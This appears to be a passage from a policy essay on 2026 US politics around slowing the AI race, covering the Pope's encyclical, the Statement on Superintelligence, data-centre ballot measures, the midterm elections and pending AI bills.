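Pope Leo XIV, the first American pope, made AI the main theme of his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, released on 25 May 2026. He criticised the aim of the race, warning that it was driven by a desire for "geopolitical or commercial dominance" (CBS News, 2026). Those words fit both Washington's official goal of global dominance and the companies' hopes of profit. He also criticised its speed, calling for political involvement "capable of slowing things down when everything is accelerating", according to The Straits Times' *Pope Leo urges world to ‘slow down’ on AI*.

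Pope Leo XIV is less alarmed than many safety campaigners. In September he told journalists on his plane that he could still "sleep at night", though he cautioned against dismissing the risks (OSV News, *Pope Leo says AI concerns are real*, 2026). He worries a great deal about what people will do to each other with AI. In August he told Catholic legislators that algorithms were creating a new form of domination (Gioino, *Pope Leo XIV on AI's new 'form of domination'*, 2026).

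José Gomez, the archbishop of Los Angeles, wrote in *Pope Leo and the Church's wisdom on AI* that AI should not be left solely to engineers, companies, investors or even politicians, and that the Church must be involved. The Church has 1.4 billion members, most of them outside the United States and China, so it can draw attention to people whom neither government answers to. But those people didn't elect the pope either, and he can't consent on their behalf.

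### The Statement on Superintelligence

On 22 October 2025, safety campaigners at Tegmark's Future of Life Institute published a demand that many of these critics could sign. The Statement on Superintelligence calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers can build it safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". The signatories reject the idea that reaching superintelligence first is a victory, though they can still consider China a rival. The ban would not cover ordinary AI tools.

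The first signatories included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, and Prince Harry. Bannon and the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck signed, and so did Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser. Xue, Zeng, and Paolo Benanti, a friar who has advised the Vatican on AI, also signed. More than 100,000 people had signed by the end of 2025.

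The statement does not define "strong public buy-in". The "public" might mean Americans or everyone on Earth, and it might show its support through polls, a law, a referendum or a treaty. This vagueness made the statement easier to sign, because nationalists and internationalists could interpret it differently. But any government that adopted the condition would have to decide whose support counts and how to measure it.

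### The opponents' case

Trump rejects both the warnings about AI and the calls to regulate it. On 14 September 2026, he called the claim that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax" and asked when the leaders of any industry had ever requested rules that could bankrupt them, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). That week he also said the only guardrail the country needed was a "smart president", referring to himself. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, made the more familiar argument that a moratorium would make America lose its "edge to China" and endanger every family's security.

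Conservative writers mostly agree. Leavy called Amodei's proposal to pace AI a gift to China. The Washington Free Beacon's editorial *Hey Dario* (2026) argues that pacing AI together with China would give up the American lead. It accepts that Americans are worried about AI but says they also want to win.

The editorial quotes the investor David Sacks, who now chairs Trump's council of science advisers. Sacks told AI companies to slow down if they wanted to, and to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". He suspected they wanted a cartel and a government approval system that would replace their liability for harmful products. In his view, companies whose models misbehave already face liability and lose customers.

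His suspicion has a precedent. Philip Morris, the largest American cigarette company, supported a 2009 law that put tobacco under federal regulation, while smaller rivals complained that it would protect Philip Morris's market share. Bannon likewise says new AI rules could give the largest companies a "moat". Congress could reduce the problem by setting lighter duties for smaller firms, as the FRONTIER Act would do with audits. But Sacks's alternative has a gap too, because a company that can pay for the damage from a cyberattack still can't cover a catastrophe that costs more than the company is worth.

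Libertarians object to Hawley's rules as well as to Sanders's. In 2025 Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that would make developers of advanced AI submit their systems to the Energy Department for approval before releasing them, or pay $1 million a day. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) objected that complying would take time and money that could otherwise go into keeping the American lead.

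Many Democrats support the race too. President Biden's officials wanted the largest possible technological lead over China, and Democratic leaders had appointed some of the commissioners who proposed a Manhattan Project for AGI. Otterbein and Thompson (2026) reported in *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI development* that in August 2026, likely candidates for the party's 2028 presidential nomination were avoiding Sanders's call for a pause.

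Fear of China can also lead Democrats to want more regulation. Senator Elizabeth Warren said that Congress had to pass laws "to protect our nation", according to Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026).

Other opponents of a pause object to Sanders consulting foreign scientists. Before the April meeting, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent attacked him for "inviting foreign nationals to tell the United States how to regulate AI", according to Responsible Statecraft. Sanders answered that if Trump could sit down with Xi, scientists from the two countries could sit down together, Semafor reported in *Sanders convenes US, Chinese scientists on AI* (2026).

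The opponents' best reply on consent is still that voters elected Trump, who holds office until January 2029. But voters also elect Congress, and in November 2026 many of them chose candidates who had promised the opposite.

### Data centres on the ballot

On 3 November, voters in ten states decided between 41 and 47 local measures on data centres, depending on the source. The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, a town of fewer than 1,000 people. Voters there rejected a requirement to hold public hearings before approving large industrial projects, according to Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms*. Nearly half the measures were in Ohio, where the cities of Urbana and Hubbard banned data centres by majorities of more than three to one.

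These votes are the closest the United States has come to a referendum on the AI race. The country has no national referendums, but many towns and counties let residents put questions on the ballot, and more than half of the measures began that way. Some places now require voters' approval before anyone builds a data centre, according to Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections*. In Kansas, one measure bans the data centres that use the most water for ten years, and only another public vote can lift the ban, The New Republic reported in *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026).

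Slade, Stockton and colleagues, in *The midterms’ biggest loser is a political lesson*, counted only 265,967 votes on the measures, 77% of them for restrictions. The measures were also about data centres, not superintelligence or China. Landes (2026), in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, argues that voters were mostly thinking of electricity bills, noise and strained infrastructure. Someone who votes against a data centre may be happy for it to be built in the next county.

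Local bans have done little so far to slow the race. Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers comprehensively defeated at US midterm elections* reported that more than 300 bans had delayed only three projects, which would have used 2.3 gigawatts. Companies expect to open 38 gigawatts of data centres by 2027. Public opposition may have more effect before a ban is needed. Food & Water Watch counted more than $130 billion worth of proposed projects that developers had cancelled in 2026 by July, though some may reappear elsewhere.

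### AI in the 2026 midterms

Democrats won at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and 56 Senate seats to 44, according to Lau and colleagues. In an NBC exit poll, 56% of voters said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Several winners had made the issue central to their campaigns. In Texas, Gina Hinojosa promised an immediate moratorium on data centres and became the state's first Democratic governor in 31 years. In Ohio, Sherrod Brown called his Republican opponent "the face of data centers" and took his Senate seat by 50% to 45%, according to Fox 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026).

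One analyst's claim to Reuters that the elections looked more like a referendum on AI than on Trump is too strong, because Democrats gained seats across the country and their victories don't show how many votes AI changed. The exit poll also combined AI with data centres, and voters who called AI a major factor might have been in favour of it. In a poll of Wisconsin voters before the election, data centres ranked below the cost of living, immigration and the economy. It is safer to conclude that opposing data centres did not prevent candidates from winning, even in Texas, which has more than 400 of them.

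### What critics have won in government

New York has enacted a one-year pause on new data centres, the critics' largest victory in any state. Hinojosa has promised the same for Texas. Congress has also refused to override states' power to regulate AI.

Congress has been more receptive to protecting children and household budgets than to slowing AI. The table draws on WLRN, Hawley, Reason, Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), and Heffernan's *Democrats' AI Spending Curtailment* (2026), which attacks the two most ambitious bills.

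| Bill | What it would do | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act | Protect households from the energy costs of data centres, and change how projects get permits | The Senate voted 73–25 to advance it in November 2026 |
| GUARD Act (Hawley) | Punish companies whose chatbots solicit children sexually or coach them towards self-harm | A Senate committee passed it 22–0 in April 2026 |
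| AI Kill Switch Act | Make developers keep a way to shut down advanced AI | Members of both parties introduced it in July 2026 |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (Hawley and Blumenthal) | Require federal approval before companies release advanced AI | Introduced in September 2025 |
| AI Data Center Moratorium Act (Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez) | Stop companies from building or upgrading large AI data centres until Congress passes protections | 20 Democratic co-sponsors in the House |
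| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (Sanders and Casar) | Pause advanced AI and permanently ban superintelligence | 12 Democratic co-sponsors in the House and no hearing by the time Heffernan wrote in November |

Sanders and Casar's *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* goes well beyond the Statement on Superintelligence. It would ban AI that can match people "across a broad range of domains or tasks", which many researchers would call AGI. The statement concerns AI that would far surpass everyone at nearly all mental work, and it would let governments lift the ban once two conditions were met. The bill has no such conditions, and people who recklessly broke the ban could face up to 20 years in prison.

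The bill's temporary pause would cover every system trained with at least 10²⁵ calculations and last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had staff and rules. The EU uses the same figure to identify models that need extra safety checks, but it doesn't stop companies from training them. A person could therefore consistently sign the statement and oppose the bill.

Even with their new majorities, Democrats would need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes to pass such a bill. If Trump vetoed it, they would need two-thirds of both houses, including about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators if every Democrat voted in favour. Trump prefers "self-policing". In September he and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia, signed a voluntary accord under which internal and external auditors would assess safety.

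Members of Britain's House of Lords have debated a moratorium on superintelligence, but a debate there does not bind the government, and Britain has no moratorium.

### A shared objection without a shared plan for China

The critics agree that AI companies should not decide everyone's future by themselves, but they disagree about what is wrong with the race and what to do abroad.

| Critic | Claim they reject | What they want to do about the rivalry |
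|---|---|---|
| Sanders | Winning would be good for ordinary people | Cooperate on safety and seek a worldwide ban on superintelligence |
| Food & Water Watch | The United States is in a race with China | Stop using China as a reason to build data centres |
| Hawley | Leading requires light rules | Lead while protecting workers and families |
| Bannon | America has to hurry | Cut China off from American technology |
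| Pope Leo | Dominance is a worthy aim | Cool the competition |
| Signatories of the statement | Reaching superintelligence first would be a victory | No common position |

This is enough agreement to block data centres and legislation. Neighbours can vote against a data centre for different reasons, and senators did not need a shared philosophy to defeat the ban on state AI laws. It may also be enough to pass some new domestic laws. Sanders, Hawley and Bannon would all give a federal body power over advanced AI, though they disagree about how much it should forbid. Sanders and Hawley also want companies to pay for the electricity their data centres use.

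A programme to slow the race also needs a policy on China. Sanders's data centre bill would ban exports of AI hardware to countries without comparable laws, so he and Bannon could support the same restriction on chips. But Sanders's bill would let China get the hardware by adopting similar protections, which would give Beijing a reason to accept limits. Bannon wants to shut China's AI down, which would give Beijing little reason to accept them.
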